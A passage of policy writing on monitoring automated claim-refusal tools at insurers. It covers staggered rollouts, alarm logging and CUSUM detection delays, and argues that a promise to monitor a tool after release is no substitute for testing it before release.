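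A regulator that lacks the staff to start monitoring at all insurers at once could use the staggered start to test its effect. It could choose the order at random and review a sample of refusals at every insurer from the beginning. Lower error rates at the insurers that started early would be good evidence that monitoring helps. At a minimum, each insurer should log what it did after every alarm. An insurer that has closed 20 alarms without changing anything either has a badly set threshold or isn't using its monitor.

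### The objection that monitoring excuses weak testing

Monitoring can make a bad system look safe. The insurer's monthly check, for example, would miss a decline to 15% about 45% of the time. The insurer can reduce this risk by printing that miss rate beside every passing result.

A more serious worry is that a promise to monitor will replace testing before release. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows something close to this when a bank has an urgent business need. The bank may then use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use as possible safeguards.

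This is a bad exchange for faults that a test could have found. With a threshold of 4, the insurer's CUSUM needs about 250 reviewed files on average to detect an error rate of 15%. Before release, clinicians could review 250 files from a trial on past requests in about 83 hours, for €7,500, and would usually notice the problem. Waiting for the live monitor requires roughly as many reviewed files, and the tool wrongly refuses 620 extra patients in the meantime.

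No test on past requests could have revealed next year's clinical guideline, or the phrases that clinics learn to use once the tool is live, so monitoring is needed to detect these changes however good the test was. A regulator can keep testing and monitoring separate by requiring the same accuracy at release from every system, whether or not its provider promises to monitor it.
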